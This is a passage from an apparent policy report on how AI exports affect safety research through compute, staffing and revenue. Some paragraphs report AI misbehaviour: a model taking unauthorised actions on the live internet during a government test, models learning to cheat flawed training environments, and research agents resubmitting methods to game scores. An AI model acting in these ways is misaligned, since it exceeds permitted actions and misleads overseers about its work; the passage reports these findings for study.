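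Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share of its compute would have shrunk, because the 20 percent applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023. If its compute doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 1.25 percent of the total by July 2027.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The required spending would grow with a company's budget, but the proposal covers money rather than compute, so a company could meet it by hiring many safety researchers and giving them few chips.

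The AI Futures Project wants the US government to set minimum shares of compute that AI companies must use for serving outside customers and for safety research. In its example, the minimums are 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. These shares would apply once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, or earlier if that point is close. The project would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent and raise it as regulators learned how to enforce it. It recommends testing a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now.

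The table applies these shares to Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

| Rule | Compute for safety research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimated share, 6% of research compute | $0.36bn |
| AI Futures Project's trial, 5–20% of all compute | $0.45bn–$1.79bn |
| Gan's constant customer-funded share, 14.8% of all compute | $1.32bn |
| One third of research compute | $1.98bn |
| AI Futures Project's later minimum, 25% of all compute | $2.24bn |

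Safety research would have had nearly twice as much compute under the 25 percent minimum as it would have had if Anthropic had ended foreign sales and given it all the freed compute.

Exports could help a company comply with the AI Futures Project's rules. Anthropic used at most about a third of its compute for paying and free users in the first half of 2026, so it would have had to at least double that share to reach 70 percent. Foreign customers would make it easier to find enough demand. The compute for both minimums would come from capability research, which would lose far more than in any of Gan's main cases.

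### Telling safety compute from capability compute

A regulator can enforce a minimum share of compute for safety research only by checking how chips are used. Cloud companies can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites. It is harder to tell whether an experiment serves safety or capability, because the same experiment can serve both. A company also knows much more about its experiments than a regulator does, and it has a reason to describe as many as possible as safety research.

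Counting published papers would probably exaggerate the share of leading AI laboratories' work that goes to safety. In the LessWrong discussion *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a commenter pointed out that these laboratories rarely publish work that improves their best models, while many do publish commercially useful safety research.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this classification by requiring companies to publish the code and results of all research they count towards the safety minimum. If a company used this compute to make its models more powerful, its competitors would benefit too without paying for the work. Outside auditors would see the full records and could exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals how a model is built.

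Requiring publication could also hurt safety research, because a company may keep its newest models and methods out of any experiment it has to publish, leaving safety researchers to study older systems. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a low minimum partly for this reason, so that regulators can adjust the rules before much compute depends on them. As an alternative, it considers having auditors judge whether each project is safety research and estimate its commercial value to the company.

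The group expects some safety compute to advance capability even under these rules. In its projections, the 25 percent for safety research speeds up progress as much as an additional 5 percent for capability research would, so each chip in safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a chip in capability research. Gan tests the same ratio. When safety research also speeds up progress, customers get better models sooner, so the regulator could take more compute from them within the same service limit. A regulator who fixed the shares without knowing about this effect would leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. In the versions without the effect, not knowing how well safety research works raises the risk by at most 0.15 points at the same service limit.

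Companies do not yet keep the records that an auditor would need. Anthropic told investors that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The voluntary White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent auditors to check the companies' internal controls, but it does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

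One of the AI Futures Project's options needs much less auditing of this kind. It would let a company meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside AI safety non-profits. An auditor could then confirm the number of GPU-hours donated without judging the company's own experiments, although somebody would still have to decide which non-profits qualify. Donations would also offset some of the harm that higher rental prices do to these non-profits.

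## Competition for skilled staff

AI exports use staff as well as computing power, and some of the engineers who install a model in a foreign ministry could run safety experiments instead. Extra computing power helps safety research only if somebody has an experiment to run on it.

### Which skills overlap

An AI export creates work for several kinds of staff, and safety research needs some of the same skills.

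| Export job | What it requires | Safety work that needs the same skills |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment engineer | Software and machine-learning engineering | Building experiments, monitors and testing tools |
| Security and compliance specialist | Network security, privacy law, export rules | Isolating models during tests, protecting weights |
| Local evaluator | Test design, statistics, the local language | Measuring what models can do and tend to do |
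| Salesperson | Negotiation, knowledge of the buyer's industry | Almost none |

Someone who can build a reliable test of whether a model gives correct tax advice in Arabic can probably also build a test of whether it lies under pressure. Alignment research overlaps less with deployment work, because the researcher has to work out why a model behaves as it does and design an experiment to test that explanation. When Anthropic advertised jobs on a research team working alongside its Safeguards organisation, which builds protections into its products, it asked for people with "strong experimental skills".

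Other safety jobs need knowledge that few deployment engineers have. In July 2026 Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse of its models in areas such as nuclear weapons, explosives and financial fraud, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). A foreign contract is unlikely to take an explosives expert away from that work.

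### A small field beside a large employer

By one count from September 2025, the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, twice as many as in 2022. The count covers about 70 organisations, with staff numbers estimated mostly from their websites. The true total could be well above 600, because the count misses people who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. It may also be too low for some of the organisations it covers, since a researcher at one of them said it had about 18 people, not the 10 counted.

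The AI companies are much larger. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That total includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

In the 2025 count, 40 people at Anthropic worked on technical safety, equal to about 4 percent of its staff at the end of 2024. If managers picked engineers for a foreign project at random, roughly one in 25 would come from safety research. Managers would more likely start with engineers who already work with customers, so the share could be lower. It could also be higher for a project that needs a lot of evaluation or security work.

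Exports can take people from safety research in three ways. A laboratory can move its existing staff to export work, exporters can bid up pay until other employers can't afford the people they need, and newcomers can choose careers in deployment instead of research.

### Moving existing staff

Reassignment is the fastest way commercial exports draw staff away from safety research. A laboratory that wins a contract in March cannot train new engineers by April, so anyone it assigns to the project has to leave other work. When that person is a safety researcher, the loss to safety research ends with the project, unless the researcher stays in the new job or the project delays an experiment that had to happen before a model's release.

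Anthropic reassigned many staff in the other direction in 2026. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from pretraining (training a model on a very large body of text) and reinforcement learning (training it on tasks with rewards). Product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company disclosed these changes on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

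The 150 engineers amount to less than 3 percent of Anthropic's September headcount, but they outnumber the staff of any single safety organisation in the 2025 count. Their move shows that a laboratory can shift product staff to security and reliability work within weeks when its managers think the need is urgent. It doesn't show that product engineers can do alignment research, because the new work is close to what they did before. The reliability work also benefits customers.

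Anthropic put security ahead of other work "including research" where necessary, which may have delayed some safety research. The company does not specify which research had to wait.

Further moves of this kind are likely. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and many of them will need people from many departments. A company that has sent its spare engineers to customers abroad would find these efforts harder to staff, though a large deployment team also gives a company more engineers to call on in an emergency.

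Anthropic was also short of people to check its training that spring. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, simulated tasks with a rule for awarding points. If a flaw in the rule lets the model score without doing the task, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of those in use. The extra work came from training more capable models, so ending foreign sales would not have removed it.

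### Bidding up pay

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel between July and September 2026, or about $322,000 per employee for the three months, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Nearly two thirds of that was stock. The rest comes to about $460,000 a year per employee, but this includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, so the average salary is lower.

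Non-profits have far less to spend. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the annual budget of METR at $5 million and of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, at $15 million. These are one writer's estimates, and at least one looks wrong, because dividing them by the staff numbers in the 2025 count gives METR about $160,000 per person for pay, compute and everything else, and Apollo nearly $800,000. Even if the combined figure is off by half, the two organisations spend less in a year than Anthropic spends on personnel in two days.

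Non-profits also can't offer shares. Anthropic's outstanding stock options had a paper value of about $98 billion on 30 June 2026, according to International Business Times UK, and holders could not yet exercise about $48 billion of that. An employee who leaves for a non-profit usually gives up any unvested options, so leaving can cost much more than the difference in salary.

Exports can widen the pay gap between AI companies and non-profits, because an exporter needs more engineers and its foreign revenue raises the value of the shares it can offer them. Suppose a non-profit has $6 million a year for salaries and employs 20 people at $300,000 each. If it has to raise pay by a fifth to keep staff, it can afford only 16 people. It may not have to match the whole increase, because some researchers accept lower pay for work they consider important. But rents in cities where AI companies employ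 thousands of people limit how little those researchers can accept.

The largest offers, however, seem to come from the race to build better models. Export work, such as connecting a model to a ministry's database, does not require offers that large. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered some of his best staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. OpenAI later announced a $1.5 million bonus to keep its staff. Altman was describing a rival's conduct, but Anthropic also told investors that competition for qualified employees was exceptionally intense and had grown considerably.

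If Anthropic stopped selling abroad, Meta and OpenAI would still bid for the same researchers. Anthropic would have less money to offer them, since just over a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. Non-profits might then find it easier to hire, but Anthropic's safety team might find it harder to keep people whom a competitor wants for capability research.

### Drawing newcomers into deployment

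The third effect is slower and harder to see, because nobody records the research careers that people did not begin. The trend in the 2025 count is 21 percent growth a year, or about 125 more people on a base of 600. Anthropic added about 4,400 employees in the 21 months to September 2026, an average of about 125 every two and a half weeks.

Much of Anthropic's hiring was to serve customers abroad. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the company would triple its international workforce that year and quintuple its applied AI team, which helps customers use its models. It planned to fill more than 100 new positions across Dublin, London and Zurich and to open its first Asian office, in Tokyo.

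Those roughly 100 positions nearly equal a year's growth in the number of people doing technical safety research. If one in ten went to somebody who would otherwise have entered the field, the field lost about ten people, or 8 percent of its growth for the year. The one in ten is only an illustration, because Reuters does not report where the recruits were to come from. Many may have come from banks and software companies and never considered safety research.

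If a newcomer takes a deployment job and never moves to safety research, the field loses more than it does when an existing researcher is reassigned. A deployment engineer with five years' experience knows a great deal about customers and data systems but may have to accept a junior position and lower pay to start in alignment research. Some deployment skills are useful in safety research, particularly in evaluation, and an engineer who has watched a model fail in a hospital may have a better idea of what needs studying.

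The number of experienced researchers available also affects how many newcomers the field can take. Programmes such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program introduce people to safety research by pairing them with an established researcher. If a laboratory moves a supervisor to a foreign contract for six months, it may lose both the supervisor's research and a place for a newcomer.

### What foreign offices add

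An office abroad can hire people who would never have worked for an American safety team. If an engineer in Tokyo can't get an American visa or doesn't want to leave Japan, hiring them locally doesn't take staff away from safety research in San Francisco.

An AI company's overseas office is more likely to compete with safety research for staff if it is in London, where Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute both employ safety researchers. An evaluation specialist hired there to serve European banks might otherwise have joined DeepMind or the Institute. An overseas office's effect on safety research therefore depends on where it is and which jobs it fills.

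A company can also do safety research in its foreign offices. If it already has premises, lawyers and a payroll in Zurich, it can add a few researchers there cheaply. It might not have opened the office without customers in the region.

Deployment may also help safety research by showing researchers what goes wrong. Anthropic expected the research team working alongside its Safeguards organisation to get rapid feedback on whether its safety methods work, and experience using them in real products. Foreign customers can reveal problems that American customers don't, such as a filter that catches a dangerous request in English but misses it in Korean. The benefit probably shrinks as sales grow, since the tenth bank to become a customer in a country is less likely to reveal a new failure than the first.

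Some of the most useful findings from abroad have come from testers rather than customers. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model running without its cyber safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says earlier testing by the American and British government institutes materially improved the security of Anthropic's systems. The British testers add to the number of people working on safety, but Anthropic did not have to sell anything in Britain to get their help.

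Foreign sales also create safety jobs directly. A laboratory with users in more countries has to hire people to stop more attempts at misuse, in more languages. Most of this work, like running the misuse filters, will do little to align later models unless some of the new staff have time for research.

### Agents in place of researchers

AI agents can now do part of a safety researcher's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them train small open-weight models to stop misbehaving. The study covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

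For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for around 30 minutes on one H200 chip and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could build on one another's results. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used data from the tests.

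The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each test:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

- The baseline is the untrained model's score.
- The optimum is the highest possible score.

A method that raises a model's score from 60 to 70 on a test with a maximum of 100 closes 0.25 of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. Closing 0.4 of the gap on one test and 0.1 on another gives a mean of 0.2, and a method that brings no improvement on one of the tests scores zero. Methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

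For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours developing each idea. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

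The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of what a researcher normally does. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved every test without harming the model's other abilities, which suggests the task was hard to do in one try.

The agents also did about as well when they chose their own starting point as when they started from a human idea. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs of each kind.

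### From a shortage of people to a shortage of compute

An agent in the study cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or about $490 at Ornn's late November price for an H200. The whole search cost around $1,450, excluding compute for scoring and for checking the code. Paying a human researcher to spend the full eight hours on one idea cost $1,200.

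This kind of research now depends mainly on compute, much of it the same serving compute that customers use. If the $4 per agent-hour reflects the price that customers pay, $1 million of sales to a foreign bank uses enough inference for 250,000 agent-hours, or 28 agents running continuously for a year. The same sum would pay for a little over three human researchers for a year at $150 an hour. An export that needs none of a laboratory's safety staff could still displace a good deal of safety research if the laboratory is short of serving compute and would otherwise have given the agents some of what the export uses.

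Automation also lets companies export with fewer staff. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times what it had been in the last quarter of 2024, while its headcount grew less than sixfold. Revenue per employee therefore rose to about 15 times its earlier level. Anthropic attributes this partly to the use of Claude in research, engineering, sales and operations. If the same holds for foreign sales, a given value of exports now diverts far fewer engineers from other work than it did two years ago.

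Since April 2026, the monthly value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on personnel, excluding stock. Claude increasingly runs experiments and automates evaluations and safety audits. Compute is therefore already replacing staff time at Anthropic, both in the work behind its exports and in safety research.

### Where people are still needed

The agents in the study worked on problems that somebody had already defined and found a way to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. They also acknowledge that stronger researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have produced better ideas than the 28 participants.

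Another experiment applied the approach to a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. The trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72 percent of the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment does not show that 60 hours of an agent's work can replace the company's alignment staff, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the audit covered only those ten failures.

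In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that going further carries a risk, because much of alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard for people to check. Even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, agents could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, containing an error that neither they nor the human reviewers notice. The developers would then release the model with false confidence. A test score gives some protection against this, but researchers have no good test for many of the most important questions, such as whether a model is hiding what it knows.

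A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts by the study's agents and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Harder problems will also need more compute for each attempt. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took three days on one chip instead of half an hour, 150 attempts would use 10,800 GPU-hours and cost about $70,000 at the same H200 price. A university group with $60,000 could not afford all 150 attempts, and any increase in rental prices from chip exports would affect the group much more than it would now.

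Cheaper AI agents could make some skilled staff scarcer. A laboratory that runs thousands of automated experiments needs people who can design good tests, notice when a result is too good to be true and decide whether a flagged case is a real problem. At Anthropic in spring 2026, for example, automated monitors flagged problems in training environments faster than people could deal with them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

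Evaluation is also one of the areas where export jobs and safety research overlap most. A foreign government that buys an AI system needs people who can judge whether it works properly and safely in the country's hospitals and courts. If AI agents take over more of the coding and routine experiments, laboratories and their customers abroad will compete less for ordinary engineers and more for people who can tell whether an AI system's work is right.

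## Export revenue and the funding of safety research

Serving foreign customers takes up a laboratory's chips and its engineers' time, but those customers also pay for both. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. About $5.7 billion of that came from abroad if the foreign share was the same as in 2025.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Anthropic's revenue first pays for the compute used to serve customers. Tom's Hardware calculated from the IPO filing that 85 cents of each dollar remained after that cost, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing took another 19 cents, which left 66 cents for research, staff and everything else.

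| Use of revenue, first half of 2026 | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Compute for paying customers | 15 |
| Partner fees and marketing | 19 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 36 |
| Staff and other costs | 34 |
| Total | 104 |

The total exceeds 100 because Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*. About 2 of the 36 cents went to safety research, if its share throughout the period was the 6 percent that Anthropic estimated for one week in July.

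Safety researchers' pay adds to the cost of compute. In the 2025 count, 40 people did technical safety work at Anthropic. At the company's average personnel cost of $322,000 a quarter, they would have cost about $26 million over six months. If their number has grown as fast as the company since the end of 2024, the cost is about $145 million. Compute and pay together then come to between 2.4 and 3.1 cents of each dollar.

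Anthropic can keep more or less than the average from a foreign sale, depending on how the customer buys. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales through their platforms in 2025. Anthropic pays no such fee when a foreign bank buys from it directly.

### What one more dollar adds

A laboratory may spend none of the revenue from a new foreign contract on safety research, or a much larger share than it spends on average. Suppose a laboratory with $10 billion of revenue has set its safety budget for the year at $300 million, or 3 cents per dollar. In June it wins a foreign contract worth $100 million. At that rate, safety research would get another $3 million, but if managers keep to the budget, it gets nothing. If the new revenue instead leads them to approve a $20 million safety experiment they had rejected for lack of money, safety research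 gets 20 cents of each new dollar.

By mid-2026, Anthropic's cash and easily sold investments came to roughly $132 billion, and Muppidi and Hirsch report that the company earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months. That interest would have paid for the estimated $0.36 billion of safety compute nearly three times over. Chips were scarcer than cash, so an extra dollar of foreign revenue that spring probably added very little to safety research.

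The formula from the second section gives a rough idea of how much additional safety spending would have been enough. Foreign customers used roughly $0.83 billion of compute. If that compute would otherwise have gone to research in the usual proportions, and no extra supply arrived within the six months, safety research lost about $0.05 billion. Anthropic had about $3.8 billion left from the foreign sales after serving costs, fees and marketing. It would have had to spend 1.3 percent of that on additional safety research to make up the loss.

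On average, Anthropic spent 3.3 percent of what it had left on safety compute. If it spent the same share of foreign money, exports added a net $0.08 billion to safety research. If none of the foreign money went to safety research, exports cost it $0.05 billion. Without exports, however, the compute would most likely have gone to waiting American customers, who would have paid about the same. In that case exports caused no loss and brought in no extra profit, so they made almost no difference to safety research in those months.

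### Why companies say that sales pay for safety

AI companies have long argued that they can only make powerful models safe if they build such models themselves. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with the effects of advanced AI. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers need access to such systems. Training these systems costs billions of dollars, and revenue from customers covers part of that cost.

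Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also claims that safety attracts customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told Fortune businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, a laboratory with more foreign customers has more to gain from safety research and will spend more on it without being required to. As with the French patents, the link is weaker for research with little commercial value.

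Anthropic has told investors in general terms how it uses its money. Its strategy is to reinvest revenue in research, talent and computing, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. When it raised $65 billion in May 2026, it said the money would support safety and interpretability research as well as more compute and products, as the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) notes. It plans to spend the money from its share sale on computing infrastructure and hiring, among other things, but Outlook Business's summary of these plans does not mention safety.

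The companies' argument is strongest for research that needs the internals of the newest models, because only companies that can afford to build those models have them. It is weaker for the many experiments that researchers can run on small open-weight models, such as the ones that Chen and colleagues' agents trained on a single chip.

### Whether investors would have paid anyway

Investors might have funded the same research even if the companies had no customers. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 to develop AI that people could better understand and control, and another $580 million in 2022, when it had about 40 staff, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. It did not release Claude until March 2023. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything.

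But safety research on the newest models now costs far more than that. The $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two funding rounds would have covered about three weeks of its compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

Customers have also paid for most of what Anthropic has spent. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and had about $132 billion left, so it had spent about $9 billion of investors' money. Its revenue since the start of 2023 was roughly $21 billion. The remaining investment could have covered that sum, but investors might have put in much less if Anthropic had sold nothing.

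Revenue seems to have persuaded investors. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, which means it raised almost $1.40 of new capital for each dollar of annual revenue. A dollar of export revenue may therefore bring in more money for research by attracting investors than through the profit on the sale. But investors might have been just as willing to invest if the growth had come from the United States, where Anthropic also had more demand than it could meet.

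### Revenue for capability research

The same revenue also helps to make AI more powerful sooner, because capability research gets far more of it than safety research does.

Anthropic argues that a safety-minded laboratory at the front of the field can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its precautions. But *Two Anthropics*, an essay updated in August 2026, points out that to influence its rivals, Anthropic has to keep up with them in building the technology it calls dangerous, and that they have less reason to copy it once it competes for their customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but this could be because all three companies face similar pressure from regulators.

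An export sale's effect on safety funding depends largely on what the foreign customer would have done otherwise. If a bank in Seoul chooses Claude over a model from a company that spends less on safety, the sale shifts money towards safety research without increasing the industry's revenue. If the bank would otherwise have bought no AI at all, the sale gives the industry more money for both safety and capabilities research, and most of it goes to capabilities.

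### Dependence on customers

Revenue can also make a company reluctant to put safety first. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. If Anthropic delayed a model for further testing, for example, any one of them could leave and noticeably reduce its revenue.

Enforcing safety rules can also cost money. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including other laboratories that train their models on Claude's responses. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of the $33 billion in revenue it earned in the first nine months.

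Critics see commercial pressure behind Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that a company that had just raised $30 billion from investors expecting growth could not stop while its competitors raced ahead. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic kept the pledge while its value rose from $4 billion to $183 billion, and dropped it at $380 billion.

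The timing is weak evidence, because competitors' models were improving over the same period. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* itself reports that GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, largely accepted Anthropic's defence. GovAI agreed that a company gains little by pausing alone, and that Anthropic had not weakened any of its existing protections. It also warned that companies with frameworks modelled on Anthropic's might drop their own commitments.

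Anthropic has also turned customers away. After it opposed the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Trump administration moved to restrict its government business. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, including their subsidiaries abroad. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

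### What evidence would settle the argument

Anthropic's decision to stop selling to Chinese-owned companies could help economists measure how much safety research depends on exports, because the company gave up foreign revenue for reasons unrelated to its safety budget. If Anthropic published its safety spending for each quarter of 2025 and 2026, economists could check whether that spending fell below its earlier trend. Anthropic had much less cash when it stopped these sales than in mid-2026, so losing income was more likely to affect its budgets.

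To test whether investors would replace lost export revenue, researchers need a laboratory whose foreign sales fall while its domestic sales hold steady. If it can still raise money on similar terms, its investors were probably not counting on exports. Comparing Google DeepMind with laboratories that depend on model sales would also help, because DeepMind's parent company can fund research from advertising. If DeepMind's safety budget grows as fast as the other laboratories' budgets, foreign customers matter less to safety funding than the companies claim.

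Analysts could study how managers use unexpected money by comparing a company's planned and actual spending on safety and capability research in quarters when revenue beats the forecast. The company would need to disclose these figures, preferably to an auditor. The effect of depending on customers is harder to measure, because a researcher who expects managers to refuse a delay may never ask for one. Records of requests to postpone a release, and of the customer deadlines at the time, would miss the cases in which nobody asked.

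### Gifts from AI fortunes

Export profits also raise the value of a company's shares, and shareholders can give some of that wealth to safety researchers elsewhere. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, though Mint describes the pledges as non-binding. Each founder plans to sell 3,378,378 shares when the company goes public, which would raise about $250 million at an assumed price of $74 a share. If all seven gave away 80 percent of that money and a tenth of the gifts went to safety research, the field would receive $140 million, seven times Astral Codex Ten's estimate of the combined annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research.

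Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to donate, and about half of them take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Many of these employees work on AI safety or know people who do, so some of the donations may well go to the field. But employees choose the recipients, and the company has not said which ones they chose.

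In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put a further 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At $74 a share, the fund's 847 million shares would be worth about $63 billion. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund* reported that the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a non-profit. Anthropic's suggested uses for the money include donations to non-profits, payments to groups of people and help for workers whose jobs AI affects, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Safety research was not among them, though donations to non-profits could fund it.

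The gifts already under way have mostly gone to purposes other than safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay fellows to work at non-profits and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, a total of at least $4 million. Anthropic has also donated to Public First Action, a policy group, and has itself called for tighter controls on chip exports. Some of the income from its foreign customers may therefore help to limit other companies' exports.

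Shares in OpenAI fund a foundation of comparable size. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience" (technical ways to reduce the risks of AI) but didn't say how it would divide the money. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion on these and other causes over the following year.

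| Source | Announced amount | Amount named for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their wealth, non-binding | None |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $63bn in shares | None |
| Anthropic's grants to host organisations | At least $4m | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn | An unspecified part |
| OpenAI's alignment grants, from December 2023 | $10m | $10m |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, February 2026 | $7.5m | $7.5m |

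Only the last two rows list a sum for safety research, and both are commitments that OpenAI pays out over time. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, funds independent research. The two sums total $17.5 million, about a twentieth of what Anthropic's own safety compute cost in six months. However, the money goes to people outside the companies, who get no share of a laboratory's chips.

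### Foreign states that invest and buy

Some foreign governments own part of the industry they buy from. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the parent of the chip buyer QAI, took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. Anthropic said the money would deepen its safety research and support its international expansion, but did not say how much would go to each. The Saudi company HUMAIN announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI. The two companies were already planning a large data centre in Saudi Arabia.

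A laboratory can spend all of a $1 billion investment, while $1 billion of sales leaves it about $660 million at Anthropic's margins. But it receives the investment only once, and the money counts as a gain from exports only if the investor would not have invested without the sale. Buying shares from an existing shareholder gives the laboratory no money. In 2024 an Abu Dhabi state company agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, and the money went to FTX's creditors.

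A state that is both shareholder and customer can threaten to withhold new capital and cancel its orders at the same time, which gives it more influence than an ordinary customer has, including over decisions to restrict a model or delay its release. Amodei recognised part of the problem in a staff memo that Wired published in July 2025. He wrote that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but that a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

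### Chipmakers' profits

Little of a chipmaker's export profit goes to safety research. Nvidia mostly needs the money to design its next chips and secure the means to make them. Jacobs reports in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that Nvidia has pledged to spend $500 billion over four years on expanding American manufacturing and design. In the formula, this spending leaves m near zero but may increase r in later years. A university group would then benefit from cheaper GPU-hours without receiving any of the profit.

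Chipmakers also invest in AI laboratories. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which at the same time committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft computing power that runs on Nvidia chips. If Anthropic spent all $10 billion on compute and safety research received its estimated 4 percent share, that research would get about $400 million. Much of the $10 billion would return to Nvidia as payment for chips.

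Nvidia can afford to fund safety researchers directly. It donated $25 million to President Trump's White House ballroom, more than Astral Codex Ten estimates METR and Apollo Research together spend in a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed the donation in closed-door testimony, according to Representative Gregory Meeks's account in The New Republic's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops Bombshell About His Ballroom Donation*.

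### The 25 percent fee on sales to China

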